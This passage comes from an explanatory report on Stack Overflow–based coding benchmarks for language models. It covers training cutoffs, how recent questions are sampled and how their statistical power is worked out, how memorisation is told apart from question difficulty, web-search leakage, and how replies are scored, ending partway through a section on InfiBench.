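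Splitting the questions at a model's cutoff gives the right two groups for that model, but models with different cutoffs get different groups. Kimi-K2.5's score on about 91 unseen tasks and GPT-5.4's score on about 13 therefore come from largely different questions. A fair comparison of the two models on unseen tasks would have to use only questions posted after the later cutoff, which leaves about 13.

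### How far to trust a cutoff date

A model has no direct record of when its developer stopped collecting data, so the six cutoffs taken from the models' own replies are guesses based on what they learned in training.

Two of the replies look doubtful. Kimi-K2.5 gave a cutoff 21 months before its release in January 2026, while Qwen3.5-397B gave one only a month before its release in February 2026. But when Wang and colleagues asked for library versions, the two models named versions of almost the same age, with median release dates of July 2023 for Kimi-K2.5 and June 2023 for Qwen3.5-397B.

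The researchers accept both cutoffs and conclude that Qwen3.5-397B's versions lag 31 months behind its training data, while Kimi-K2.5's lag nine months. They attribute the difference to the mix of training data, but an error in one or both cutoffs would explain it at least as well.

Kimi-K2.5 also made 95 references to versions released after its supposed cutoff. Six models with stated cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 mentioned numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025. According to the paper, the models must have guessed the next number in the series. This is possible, because version numbers follow a pattern, but some of the models may simply have later training data than their stated cutoffs suggest.

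Published cutoff dates can be wrong too. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* lists developers' stated cutoffs beside the cutoffs it detects by testing the models, and the two sometimes differ by months or years. It allows for two detected cutoffs per model, which suggests that a model's knowledge can decrease in stages.

A benchmark maker can allow for this uncertainty by leaving out questions from several months on either side of the stated cutoff. The loss matters most after the cutoff, where there are few questions to spare.

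### Question date and answer date

A question and its accepted answer can fall on opposite sides of a model's training cutoff. Suppose someone posted a question in March 2025 and the accepted answer arrived that September. A model with a May 2025 cutoff may have seen the question, but it can't have learned that answer from the site.

PinTrace uses the date of the question, whereas *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) uses the timestamp of the accepted answer. The *TiC-LM* benchmark tests models that developers keep training as new data arrives, and part of it consists of Stack Exchange posts from July 2008 to April 2024.

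The question date is safer than the answer date for selecting unseen material. An answer can't be older than its question, so if the question came after the cutoff, the answer did too. Selecting by answer date could include a 2015 question whose accepted answer came in 2025, even though the model may have trained on several other good answers to it.

For the group that a model is likely to have seen, the answer date is better than the question date, because if the answer is older than the cutoff, the question must be too. Pairs with a question from before the cutoff and an answer from after it belong in neither group. An answer from 2019 may also contain code that someone added in 2025, but the data dump's edit history shows when each edit happened.

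### Rolling sets

StackUnseen is meant to test models on questions newer than their training data, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they updated it twice a year. ProLLM's leaderboard page *Coding Assistant* (2024), last updated that June, lists 300 questions from October 2023 to March 2024. ProLLM's *StackUnseen* (2024), last updated on 14 November, lists 194 questions from March to May 2024.

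That November update is the latest one documented, so the project may have stopped adding questions. Shah and colleagues mention no newer release on their project page, which has a 2026 copyright notice. If the set still ends in May 2024, all of its questions predate the stated cutoffs of nine of the ten models in the PinTrace study. StackUnseen would then no longer test most current models on unseen questions.

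Even a well-maintained rolling set makes it hard to follow progress over time. If one model scores 70% on one release and another scores 75% on the next, the second model answered different questions, which may have been easier. The scoring can also change. ProLLM's June page mentions only automatic grading by GPT-4 Turbo, while according to the November page, GPT-4 Turbo compared the replies with known correct answers. To compare scores across two releases, a team has to run at least some of the same models on both.

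It should also run them at about the same time, because companies can change a model without changing its name. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot invented citations in academic papers. On the same set of citations, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine ones in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues also combine the schemes by tagging every citation with a fixed period (before 2023, 2023–2024, or 2025 onwards) and then interpreting each model's results in light of its cutoff. A Stack Overflow benchmark can do the same by storing each question's exact date. The team can then report the same fixed periods for every model, regroup the questions around any cutoff, and add new questions without discarding the old.

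Good date labels don't always show why some models do better than others on recent material. In *HALLMARK*, the two models that did best on recent papers had the latest training cutoffs in the main group, but both also came from Anthropic, so Kim and colleagues could not separate the effects of recent training data, the developer's methods and contamination.

### How many questions each period needs

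The usual 95% margin of error for a model's accuracy in one period is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. The margin is widest when accuracy is 50%. At that level, PinTrace's 313 tasks from 2020 give a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Its 40 tasks from 2025 give a margin of 15.5 points, so a score of 50% on them is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 65%.

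Comparing two periods takes more questions than measuring one, because both scores contain random error. To detect a difference of d between two equally large groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d² questions. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would find a real difference of that size in 80% of repeated studies. With accuracy near 50%, the numbers are:

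| Difference to detect | Questions per period |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 15 points | 175 |
| 20 points | 100 |

Higher accuracy lowers these requirements. For a fall from 90% to 80%, about 200 questions per period are enough. Clustering by library raises them.

No year in PinTrace has 390 tasks. A comparison of 2020 with 2025 has 80% power only for differences of at least 23.5 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 tasks from 2025, so adding older questions would hardly help. Even an unlimited number from 2020 would lower the detectable difference only to about 22 points.

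The requirement applies to comparing one model's results on two different sets of questions. Comparing two models on the same set usually takes fewer questions, because a team can compare their answers question by question. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to rank models within a period but too small to show how any model's performance changes between periods.

### Dividing a fixed number of questions between periods

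A team that can grade only a limited number of questions has to decide how many to take from each period. PinTrace had no target for each year, and its counts roughly follow the site's decline. It has 24% as many tasks from 2024 as from 2020, and the site received 21% as many questions in 2024 as in 2020. For 2025, the figures are 13% and 6% of the 2020 totals. Wang and colleagues explain the small number of recent tasks partly by the models' cutoffs, but their sampling method doesn't use the cutoffs, so the fall in new questions is the more likely cause.

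As with libraries, the team can sample each period in proportion to its number of questions in the archive or take an equal number from each. A third option, Neyman allocation, takes more questions from periods that are larger or have more varied scores. Each period's share of the sample is proportional to N × S, where N is its number of questions in the archive and S is the standard deviation of its scores. If answers are marked right or wrong, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion marked right.

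Suppose a team can grade 900 questions from 2020, 2023 and 2025, and expects a model to get 90% of the 2020 questions right, 80% of the 2023 questions and 50% of the 2025 questions. Stack Overflow received about 1.86 million questions in 2020, 789,000 in 2023 and 109,000 in 2025.

| Allocation | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Margin for 2025 | Margin for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 607 | 257 | 36 | 16.3 points | 2.2 points |
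| Equal | 300 | 300 | 300 | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Neyman | 541 | 306 | 53 | 13.5 points | 2.2 points |

The overall average weights each year by its share of the archive. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of that average, but in this example its advantage over proportional allocation is too small to show after rounding. It also requires a good guess, before testing, at the model's accuracy in each period, and the best allocation for one model may not be the best for another.

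Equal allocation is much better for comparing periods. It reduces the margin for the difference between 2020 and 2025 from 16.5 points under proportional allocation to 6.6, and widens the margin for the overall average by only 0.4 points. A version of Neyman's method designed for comparisons uses only S and ignores N. With 600 questions for those two years, it would take 225 from 2020 and 375 from 2025, but this would reduce the margin for the difference only to 6.4 points.

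### How many recent questions are available

Equal allocation works only if each period has enough questions, and the latest months may not. Of the 969 questions from September 2026, about 497 would get an accepted answer at the archive's overall rate of 51%. About 262 would at the 27% rate from the months after ChatGPT's release.

Han and colleagues' counts, compared with the site's annual totals, suggest that about 15% of the questions posted between late 2020 and late 2025 had the "python" tag. The libraries in the last two rows of this table are hypothetical. One appears in 10% of Python questions and the other in 0.5%.

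| Questions from September 2026 | At 51% accepted | At 27% accepted | Time to collect 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 497 | 262 | 1 to 1.5 months |
| Python | 75 | 39 | 5 to 10 months |
| A popular Python library | 7 | 4 | 4 to 8 years |
| A less common Python library | 0.4 | 0.2 | 87 years or more |

These times assume the supply stays at September's level, but it has been falling. Python questions have also declined faster than those about many other languages, so 15% may be too high. Any further filter, such as checking that the question is clear or that its code runs, would lengthen the wait.

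The months just after a model's cutoff may still have enough questions for one overall comparison. If the cutoff is the end of January 2026, a test can draw on the about 11,400 questions the site received from February to September. Under the same assumptions, 460 to 880 of them would be Python questions with an accepted answer. If the cutoff is the end of June 2026, there would be only 130 to 240 such questions. A team may therefore have to wait until well after a model's release to find out how it does on unseen Python questions.

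### Balancing by library and by year

A benchmark maker might want each library to have the same number of questions in each year, so that a change in score doesn't just reflect a change in topics. PinTrace covers 267 libraries and six years, which makes 1,602 combinations of library and year, and its 1,000 tasks are too few to cover each one.

The yearly library counts add up to 687, so 687 of the library-year cells (43%) contain at least one task and the other 915 are empty. In 2025, for example, 218 of the 267 libraries have no task. The other 49 appear in only 40 tasks, which is possible because one task can import several libraries, and most of the 49 probably appear only once.

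A larger sample would fill some cells, but not with enough questions for separate comparisons. Having 390 questions in each cell would require about 625,000 questions, and only 405,707 candidates passed PinTrace's filters. Some cells would stay empty at any sample size; for example, a library first released in 2023 has no questions from 2020.

The simplest remedy is to set separate targets for libraries and years, but not for each combination. A team could ask for about four tasks per library and equal numbers per year, and let the program choose the questions that come closest to meeting both targets. This keeps the totals fairly even, but different libraries can still dominate different years.

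Wider periods put more questions in each group. Combining 2024 and 2025 gives PinTrace 116 tasks and reduces the margin of error at 50% accuracy to about 9 points. But by the earlier estimate, only about 23 of those tasks came after Claude-Sonnet-4.6's cutoff, so a score for the combined period would mostly reflect questions the model may have seen.

In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues start with single months and merge neighbouring ones until each period has at least 500 questions. In the benchmark's Stack Exchange part, one site has 170 periods and another has only eight. Periods for a site with few questions can therefore be years long, which may hide sudden changes within them.

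Pooling combines libraries instead of date periods. For example, Flask and Django could form a web framework group, and pandas and numpy a data analysis group. This suits a team that cares more about a type of work than a particular library. However, a fall in one library's score can cancel out a rise in another's, and the most common library in a group may decide the result.

A statistical model can keep the libraries and years separate while sharing information between them. One version gives each library a level of difficulty and each year an effect that applies to all libraries. For PinTrace, this requires estimating 272 numbers instead of 1,602. Partial pooling also pulls estimates based on few questions towards the average. If a coding assistant answers both questions in a two-question cell correctly, its raw score is 100%. Adding ten imaginary questions answered at the overall average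 of 50% lowers the score to 58%, which is more believable.

If accuracy changes gradually over time, the statistical model can treat the date as continuous and use all 1,000 tasks to estimate one trend. With accuracy near 50%, PinTrace could then detect a steady fall of about three points a year, or 15 points between 2020 and 2025. If only the first and last years were compared, the fall would have to be 23.5 points to be detected. A straight-line trend would obscure a sudden drop at the cutoff, so a team looking for one should add a separate term for it.

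A statistical model fills gaps in the data with its assumptions, so it will produce an estimate for an empty cell, even one for a library that didn't exist yet. If the model assumes the same yearly effect for every library, it also can't show that performance changed more on one library than on the others. For example, numpy 2.0 came out in June 2024, and a coding assistant trained mostly on older code might do worse on numpy questions after that date than on questions about libraries that stayed the same. To detect that, a team would need enough numpy questions from both before and after the release.

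## Does a lower score on newer questions show that a model memorised the older ones?

A lower score on questions posted after a model's training cutoff is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it, because newer questions also differ from older ones in difficulty, subject and the quality of their accepted answers. Better evidence comes from comparing models with different cutoffs, rewording the questions, or looking for copied text in the replies.

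### The case for memorisation

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question posted after its cutoff. Memorisation should therefore raise scores only on older questions, and in the main comparisons on Stack Overflow questions, models do score higher on the older ones.

In 2024, Shah and colleagues ran 24 models on StackEval, whose questions end in September 2023, and on the newer StackUnseen. All 24 did worse on the newer set, by 12.5 to 37.7 percentage points. Five of them show the range:

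| Model | StackEval | StackUnseen | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 42.3% | 37.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% | 32.2 |

All the StackUnseen percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 194, so they probably come from the release that covers March to May 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models tested, but the comparison is still the largest of its kind on Stack Overflow questions.

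Alebachew and colleagues found a similar gap with StackRepoQA, which they published in 2026 but tested on two models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 out of 10 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Gaps this large would arise by chance less than 0.3% of the time.

The cutoff they used for GPT-4o, 1 June 2024, is probably wrong, because the model came out in May 2024. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a test of professional knowledge, gives the model's cutoff as October 2023. If that date is right, the "before" group contains at least seven months of questions that GPT-4o had not seen. If memorisation caused the gap, the true gap would then be larger than one point.

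Some replies in the same study nearly copied the accepted answer. On a question about Debezium, a tool that tracks changes in databases, the model used exactly the same expression as the accepted answer to read a field. On one about WireMock, which imitates web services during testing, it repeated the answer's phrase "Stateful Behaviour". Alebachew and colleagues conclude that memorisation explains much of the models' success on older questions.

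Training on an answer can help a great deal. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that accuracy on forecasting questions, where the answer is the outcome of an event, was 5 to 26 points higher for events settled before a model's cutoff. Forecasting is an extreme case, though, because nobody can reliably work out the outcome of a future event, whereas a capable model can often solve a programming problem it has never seen.

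### Other explanations for the gap

A larger share of recent Stack Overflow questions are advanced, so a model that had memorised nothing would probably still score lower on them. StackUnseen also has a category that StackEval lacks, for questions about particular new software versions. In one such question, the asker can't find a file called app.module.ts in Angular 17, because new projects in that version no longer include it by default. A model trained before Angular 17 came out would probably tell the asker to edit the missing file.

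Filtering can also affect the score gap. StackEval's oldest questions had more than five years to collect the required upvote, while StackUnseen's had only months. The newer set may therefore favour quickly solved problems, which would make the drop look smaller. If two benchmarks use different filters, the filters alone could produce a gap in either direction.

Readers have also had less time to find mistakes in newer accepted answers. Suppose that 5% of the older reference answers and 15% of the newer ones are wrong, and that the LLM judge rejects correct replies that disagree with them. A model that is right 80% of the time in both periods would score 76% on the older questions and 68% on the newer ones. The judge also has a training cutoff, so it may make more mistakes about recent software.

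The differences between models suggest that exposure isn't the only cause of the lower scores. Krishnan and colleagues list the same October 2023 cutoff for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, yet the smaller model's drop on StackUnseen was ten points larger. The two models may have trained on different data, but the simpler explanation is that harder questions lower a weaker model's score more.

In *ORQA*, which draws its questions from official documents for 116 occupations, 14 of 15 models did as well or better on questions from sources published after their cutoffs as on questions from older sources. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because Krishnan and colleagues could date the sources of only 219 of the 480 questions, and only three of those 219 had sources published after GPT-5.4's cutoff. They had also removed every question that three smaller models all answered correctly. This probably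 removed many facts that models had memorised, which would lower scores on older sources.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a difference in scores, but it doesn't remove other differences between the older and newer questions. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on earlier periods and 72.8% on later ones, with a 95% interval for the difference from −5.3 to 8.5 points. The paper notes that this interval doesn't put a limit on the possible effect of contamination, because the two groups also differed in the number of research papers and possibly in difficulty.

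### Remembering an answer and knowing a library

Even if later training improved a model's score, the model may have learned about the software without memorising the test answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) separates direct contamination, where the test items are in the training data, from derivative contamination, where only their source material is. By its definition, exposure is direct if keeping the benchmark out of the training data would have prevented it.

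In the Angular case, even if a developer removed every Stack Overflow page from the training data, the model could still learn about the new project layout from Angular's documentation. That knowledge would help with many other Angular 17 questions, whereas a memorised answer helps only with one question and its duplicates.

Both advantages disappear at the cutoff, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate them. The distinction matters to someone choosing a coding assistant. If the model had memorised old answers, its high score on old questions overstates its ability. If it doesn't know recent versions, the old score may be accurate for old software, and the lower score is a reasonable sign that it will do worse on new software.

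StackRepoQA's other experiments don't show which of the two explains its gap. Claude scored 6.95 on project-related questions when it could use both its own knowledge and a search of the project's code, but 6.11 when told to rely only on the search. Alebachew and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to memorised question-answer pairs. But the instruction also told the model to ignore everything it knew about Java and the project, and any programmer would do worse without that knowledge.

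The code search gives slightly better evidence that missing knowledge of new versions did not cause the whole drop. If it had, access to the code should have helped most on the newer questions. Instead, Claude's average rose by 0.41 on older questions and 0.24 on newer ones, so the gap grew from 1.15 to 1.32. However, the search may not have found the relevant code, since it brought only small gains in either period.

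A benchmark maker can better separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of new software versions by sorting the newer questions by whether they depend on a recent release. A 2025 question about how Python's "yield" works doesn't. If a model does much worse on such questions than on equally hard ones from 2020, new versions can't be the reason.

### Evidence from puzzles

Riddles and logic puzzles don't depend on library versions. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a sister site of Stack Overflow. Askers there almost always know the solution before they post, so an accepted answer is more reliable than on Stack Overflow.

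The main test had 255 puzzles: 163 from 2020 or earlier, 36 from 2021 to April 2026, and 56 from May and June 2026. All nine models did worse on the newest puzzles than on the oldest:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 |
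| GPT-5.6 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | April 2026 or earlier | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 or earlier | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | April 2026 or earlier | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | April 2026 or earlier | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 |

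Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 have stated cutoffs in June 2026, so their training data may already include the newest puzzles. Their drops therefore can't be attributed to the puzzles being new to them. Grok 4.7 still had the largest drop, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the third largest, so something else, such as harder puzzles, probably lowered their scores.

A separate, larger run supports this. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier but 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. Both periods came well before its training cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the decline, though older puzzles may have more copies on the web and so in the training data.

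The main results are uncertain because there are only 56 recent puzzles. Sharma and colleagues note that only the three largest drops exceed twice their standard error, and that either memorisation or increasing difficulty could explain the pattern. Six of the nine models did better on the middle group than on the oldest puzzles, although the middle group has only 36 puzzles.

The scores also leave out puzzles on which a model ran out of time or returned an error. Kimi K3's 53.5% corresponds to 23 correct answers out of 43, so 13 of the newest 56 puzzles are probably missing from its score. Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so the true drop for the slower models may be larger than the table shows.

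### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

A better test uses a second model to estimate how much harder the newer questions are. The first model has a training cutoff between the two periods, so it could have trained on only the older questions, while the second has a cutoff after both periods and could have trained on all of them. The test subtracts the second model's drop in score from the first model's. Researchers used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to estimate ChatGPT's effect on posting.

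The first model's drop has two parts, the increase in difficulty and the loss of any advantage from training on the questions:

drop of early-cutoff model = difficulty + exposure

drop of late-cutoff model = difficulty

The difference between the two drops is the effect of exposure. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Model | 2022 questions | 2025 questions | Drop in points |
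|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff December 2024 | 80% | 62% | 18 |
| B, cutoff June 2026 | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| A's drop minus B's drop | | | 8 |

Model B's training data could have included both sets, but its score still fell by 10 points, so the newer questions are probably about 10 points harder. The remaining 8 points of A's drop are the estimated effect of exposure. This estimate includes the effect of anything B learned about software released in 2025, so memorising particular answers may account for less than 8 points.

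The result depends on several assumptions. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the same method to measure how training on a text changes a model's performance on it, and names two of them. "Parallel trends" here means that without exposure, both models' scores would have fallen by the same amount. "No anticipation" means that a text has no effect on a model before the model trains on it. In this example, A must not have learned the answers to the 2025 questions from older duplicates, or the test would underestimate the effect of exposure.

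The comparison also assumes that B benefits equally from exposure to both periods. It may not, because older answers have had more time to spread to other websites, and Stack Overflow has restricted access to its data dump since 2024. If B memorised more of the 2022 answers than the 2025 ones, part of its 10-point drop is due to memorisation, so 8 points is too low an estimate.

A benchmark maker can partly check the parallel-trends assumption by running both models on questions from 2020 and 2022. Both years precede both models' cutoffs, so the two scores should fall by about the same amount. If A's score falls by 6 points more than B's between those years, most of the 8-point result probably has another cause than the cutoff.

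The method needs many questions. With 400 from each period, and two models whose results differ on about a quarter of them, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so an 8-point result would barely be distinguishable from zero. With the 163 oldest and 56 newest puzzles in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, the margin would be about 15 points.

Its published scores give different results depending on which models are compared. Scores fell by an average of 10.6 points for the six models with earlier cutoffs and 15.4 for the three with June cutoffs, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 1.6 points more than that of its successor, Opus 5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 2.6 points more than Sonnet 5.5's. Memorisation would produce differences in this direction, but these are far too small to count as evidence. The older model in each pair also ran with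 different software and no limit on its reasoning. None of these comparisons is a full test, since a June cutoff may cover only some of the newest puzzles.

### How ceiling scores break the test

The parallel-trends assumption fails when one model already answers nearly every older question correctly. The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) help to show why. Consider two models that have memorised nothing, and newer questions that cut each model's odds to a quarter:

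| Model | Older questions | Newer questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, late cutoff | 96% (24 to 1) | 86% (6 to 1) | 10 |
| Weaker, early cutoff | 80% (4 to 1) | 50% (1 to 1) | 30 |

Subtracting one drop from the other gives 20 points of apparent memorisation, although there was none. The older questions were so easy for the strong model that most of the extra difficulty of the newer ones didn't affect its score.

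The StackEval results have this pattern. GPT-4o's drop in percentage points was more than twice as large as o1-preview's. Measured in odds, however, the stronger model's drop was slightly larger: o1-preview's odds fell by a factor of 4.3, from 21:1 to 4.9:1, while GPT-4o's fell by a factor of 3.9, from 4.9:1 to about 1.3:1. Which model lost more therefore depends on the scale, and the scores don't establish which scale is right.

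Memorisation can also be hard to detect when a model would score near the maximum without it. If a model could solve 98% of the older questions without having memorised them, memorising all of them would add only two points. The best model of 2024 had already reached 95.5% on StackEval, so the older questions leave even less room to compare current models.

It helps to choose two models with similar scores on the older questions and to report the result in both percentage points and odds. A team can also remove questions that nearly every model answers correctly, but it should identify them using models other than those two, because otherwise it may remove questions that one of the two had memorised.

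### Rewording the questions

If a model depends on having seen the exact text of a question, rewording the question should lower the model's score. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) wrote two kinds of question from mathematics and physics research papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. They found that wording can determine whether a drop in score appears.

The first kind of question was a paper's summary with five important terms blanked out for the model to fill in. For the second kind, a language model wrote new problems from the paper's theorems, each needing at least five steps of reasoning. Scores on the fill-in questions were mostly lower for papers from after the models' cutoffs. On the 1,643 theorem problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers from after their cutoffs.

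Scores on the study's own fill-in questions fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models tested. With five blanks from each of 400 papers, random error alone could produce differences of that size. Scores for three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on fill-in questions from an earlier collection of papers.

The two kinds of question also test different skills, since filling in a blank depends on remembering the wording, while the new problems require a derivation. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by using a language model to reword 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, so that the same solutions still work. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on older ones, but there was no clear decline on the reworded versions.

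In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. For questions based on 40 papers in that data, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each reply. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. A model may therefore show no drop after its cutoff even if it trained on the source, and the paper warns against taking the lack of a drop as proof that a benchmark is clean.

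For a Stack Overflow benchmark, the safest approach is to test both the original questions and reworded versions. *Benchmark Contamination* advises deciding before scoring which kinds of change to make, such as new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause, and reporting both scores with their margins of error. In the DS-1000 question about finding a column whose name contains "spike", a team could change the word to "surge". If the model's code still searched for "spike", that would be strong evidence that it was recalling the original question.

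Rewording can also make a question harder or less clear, so the test needs a control set of unseen questions reworded in the same way. If rewording lowers a model's score from 80% to 70% on the older questions and from 62% to 59% on the unseen ones, memory of the wording probably accounts for only 7 of the 10 points lost on the older questions. The test needs just one model, whose knowledge of the library should help equally with the original and reworded versions. It can't detect a memorised solution that the model recalls however the question is worded.

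### Looking for copied text

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions and answers. Most developers don't publish theirs, and *Benchmark Contamination* says the honest entry on contamination for such models is often "unknown". Researchers can instead compare the model's reply with the accepted answer and look for long runs of identical text.

Short matches between a model's reply and the archived answer are weak evidence of memorisation. In one of StackRepoQA's examples, the model repeated the advice to replace Java's "int" with "Integer", which is the usual fix when a number may be missing. Another matching phrase, "Stateful Behaviour", is the title of a page in WireMock's documentation. Any well-informed programmer could have given the same replies. An unusual variable name or a copied spelling mistake is much better evidence, because a model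 is unlikely to produce either without having seen the original.

Questions posted after the cutoff show how often close matches happen by chance. If 12% of replies to older questions closely match the accepted answer, and 4% of replies to equally hard unseen questions do, then about 8% of the replies to older questions probably reflect exposure. Alebachew and colleagues give five examples of near-copies but don't report either rate.

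Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for repairs to Linux crashes in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*. Over ten attempts per bug, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 77.8% of the crashes that developers had fixed before its cutoff and 72.9% of those fixed later. Repairs with the same structure and logic as the developer's own fell from 16.7% to 13.6%.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-identical repairs were 23% more common before the cutoff, while successful repairs were only 7% more common. Memorisation would produce this pattern. In percentage points, however, the gap is smaller for near-identical repairs than for successful ones. On the first attempt, 34 of 218 older repairs and 41 of 316 newer ones were near-identical, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did check that the two groups involved similar parts of Linux and similar sizes of repair, which most before-and-after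 comparisons don't do.

### Assistants that can search the web

An answer posted after an assistant's training cutoff is guaranteed to be unseen only if the assistant can't look it up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of leakage through web search. Search results may contain the benchmark's name or question numbers, a page may reveal context that narrows down the answer, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. Stack Overflow questions are especially exposed to the third, because the accepted answer is on the same page as the question. An assistant that searches for a question's title may find the answer there, even if it was accepted only a day earlier.

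In *ORQA*, access to search raised the three best models' scores from 58–62% to 78–80%. Much of that gain may be legitimate, since finding the right regulation is part of many jobs. One question about flight attendants' pay depended on a single airline's labour agreement, which the models could find online but mostly couldn't recall.

If an assistant can look up old and new answers equally well, its score may stay level across the cutoff even if the underlying model has memorised many older answers. A team studying memorisation should turn search off and check the records to confirm that it was off. Sharma and colleagues did this for their puzzles and recorded no requests to use a tool. A few replies contained text that looked like a search command, but none of these commands ran.

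Blocking Stack Overflow's address is a weaker safeguard, because other websites copy its posts and the benchmark's published files may appear in search results.

To test an assistant with search switched on, a team can give it each question soon after posting, before anyone has answered, and save the reply. The team can grade the reply weeks later if the asker accepts an answer. This prevents the assistant from copying an answer posted to that question, though it may still find an older duplicate.

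## How is a model's reply to an archived question scored?

Benchmark makers can run a reply's code against tests, look for words or facts that a good reply should contain, or have a second language model grade it. They can also check something other than agreement with the accepted answer, such as whether the library versions in the reply will install. Tests produce few grading errors, but they take a lot of preparation and suit only questions that running code can settle. A language model can grade almost any reply, but it makes enough errors to change a benchmark's results.

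### Running tests

Most Stack Overflow questions don't include a complete program that a benchmark can run and check, so for DS-1000, Lai and colleagues turned each question into a short program with a gap for the model to fill. They added the imports, created the table or array that the asker described, and named the variable that should hold the result. If a question about charts relied on a picture, they replaced it with a written instruction, such as "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines".

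The benchmark runs the completed program on test inputs and compares its output with the correct output. Problems have 1.6 tests on average, based on the asker's examples and extra cases the researchers wrote. Some tests must allow for rounding or randomness. One problem requires random numbers that follow a particular distribution, so its test draws 10,000 numbers and checks that they are distributed much like those from a correct program.

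About 19% of the problems also require or forbid certain code. In one problem, the asker wants to remove the diagonal of a sparse matrix (one that stores only its non-zero values) without converting it to an ordinary matrix and back. Code that converts the matrix can produce the right values, but the benchmark rejects code containing a command such as ".toarray()".

Lai and colleagues checked the accuracy of the scoring by reviewing 2,800 solutions that Codex-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote for 70 of the problems. They found that 1.8% of the solutions that passed were wrong and 0.5% of those that failed were right. The wrong solutions that passed came from only four problems. Current models may make subtler mistakes, which one or two tests would be less likely to catch.

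The tests also depend on fixed library versions, including pandas 1.3.5. Pandas added a "map" method for whole tables in version 2.1, so a reply that used it would fail even though the code works today. One DS-1000 question avoids this problem by beginning "I'm using tensorflow 2.10.0", and a team reusing the benchmark could add a similar line to the others.

### How 451 questions became 1,000 problems

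Before altering the DS-1000 questions to guard against memorisation, Lai and colleagues tested this approach on 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set that programmers have copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex-002 solved the originals 72.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 50.8% when the researchers changed the wording or the surrounding code, and to 23.6% when they changed the task without making it harder for a person. In 36% of cases where the task had changed, the model still gave the original answer.

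For DS-1000, they made three kinds of altered problem:

| Alteration | Example | Problems | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: same solution | Rephrase the question | 152 | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Semantic: different solution, similar difficulty | Ask for the smallest value instead of the largest | 235 | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| Difficult rewrite | Combine several changes | 162 | 46.8% | 21.0% |

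The altered problems and the 451 originals make 1,000 problems in total. The accuracy figures are for Codex-002 and compare the altered problems with their originals. Surface and semantic changes reduce accuracy much less than they do on numpy-100. Lai and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised fewer of these solutions because they appear less often on the web.

Altering problems is slow. Even a change from "max" to "min" means editing every mention of the largest value in the question, as well as the code, the solution and the tests. The altered problems also offer less protection over time, because they have been public since 2022 and newer models may have trained on them.

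### Keywords, blanks and required facts

Questions that ask for an explanation or a configuration setting need another method. For InfiBench, Li and colleagues had specialists choose a scoring method for each question and write its criteria:

| Method | Share of questions | Example | How a reply earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
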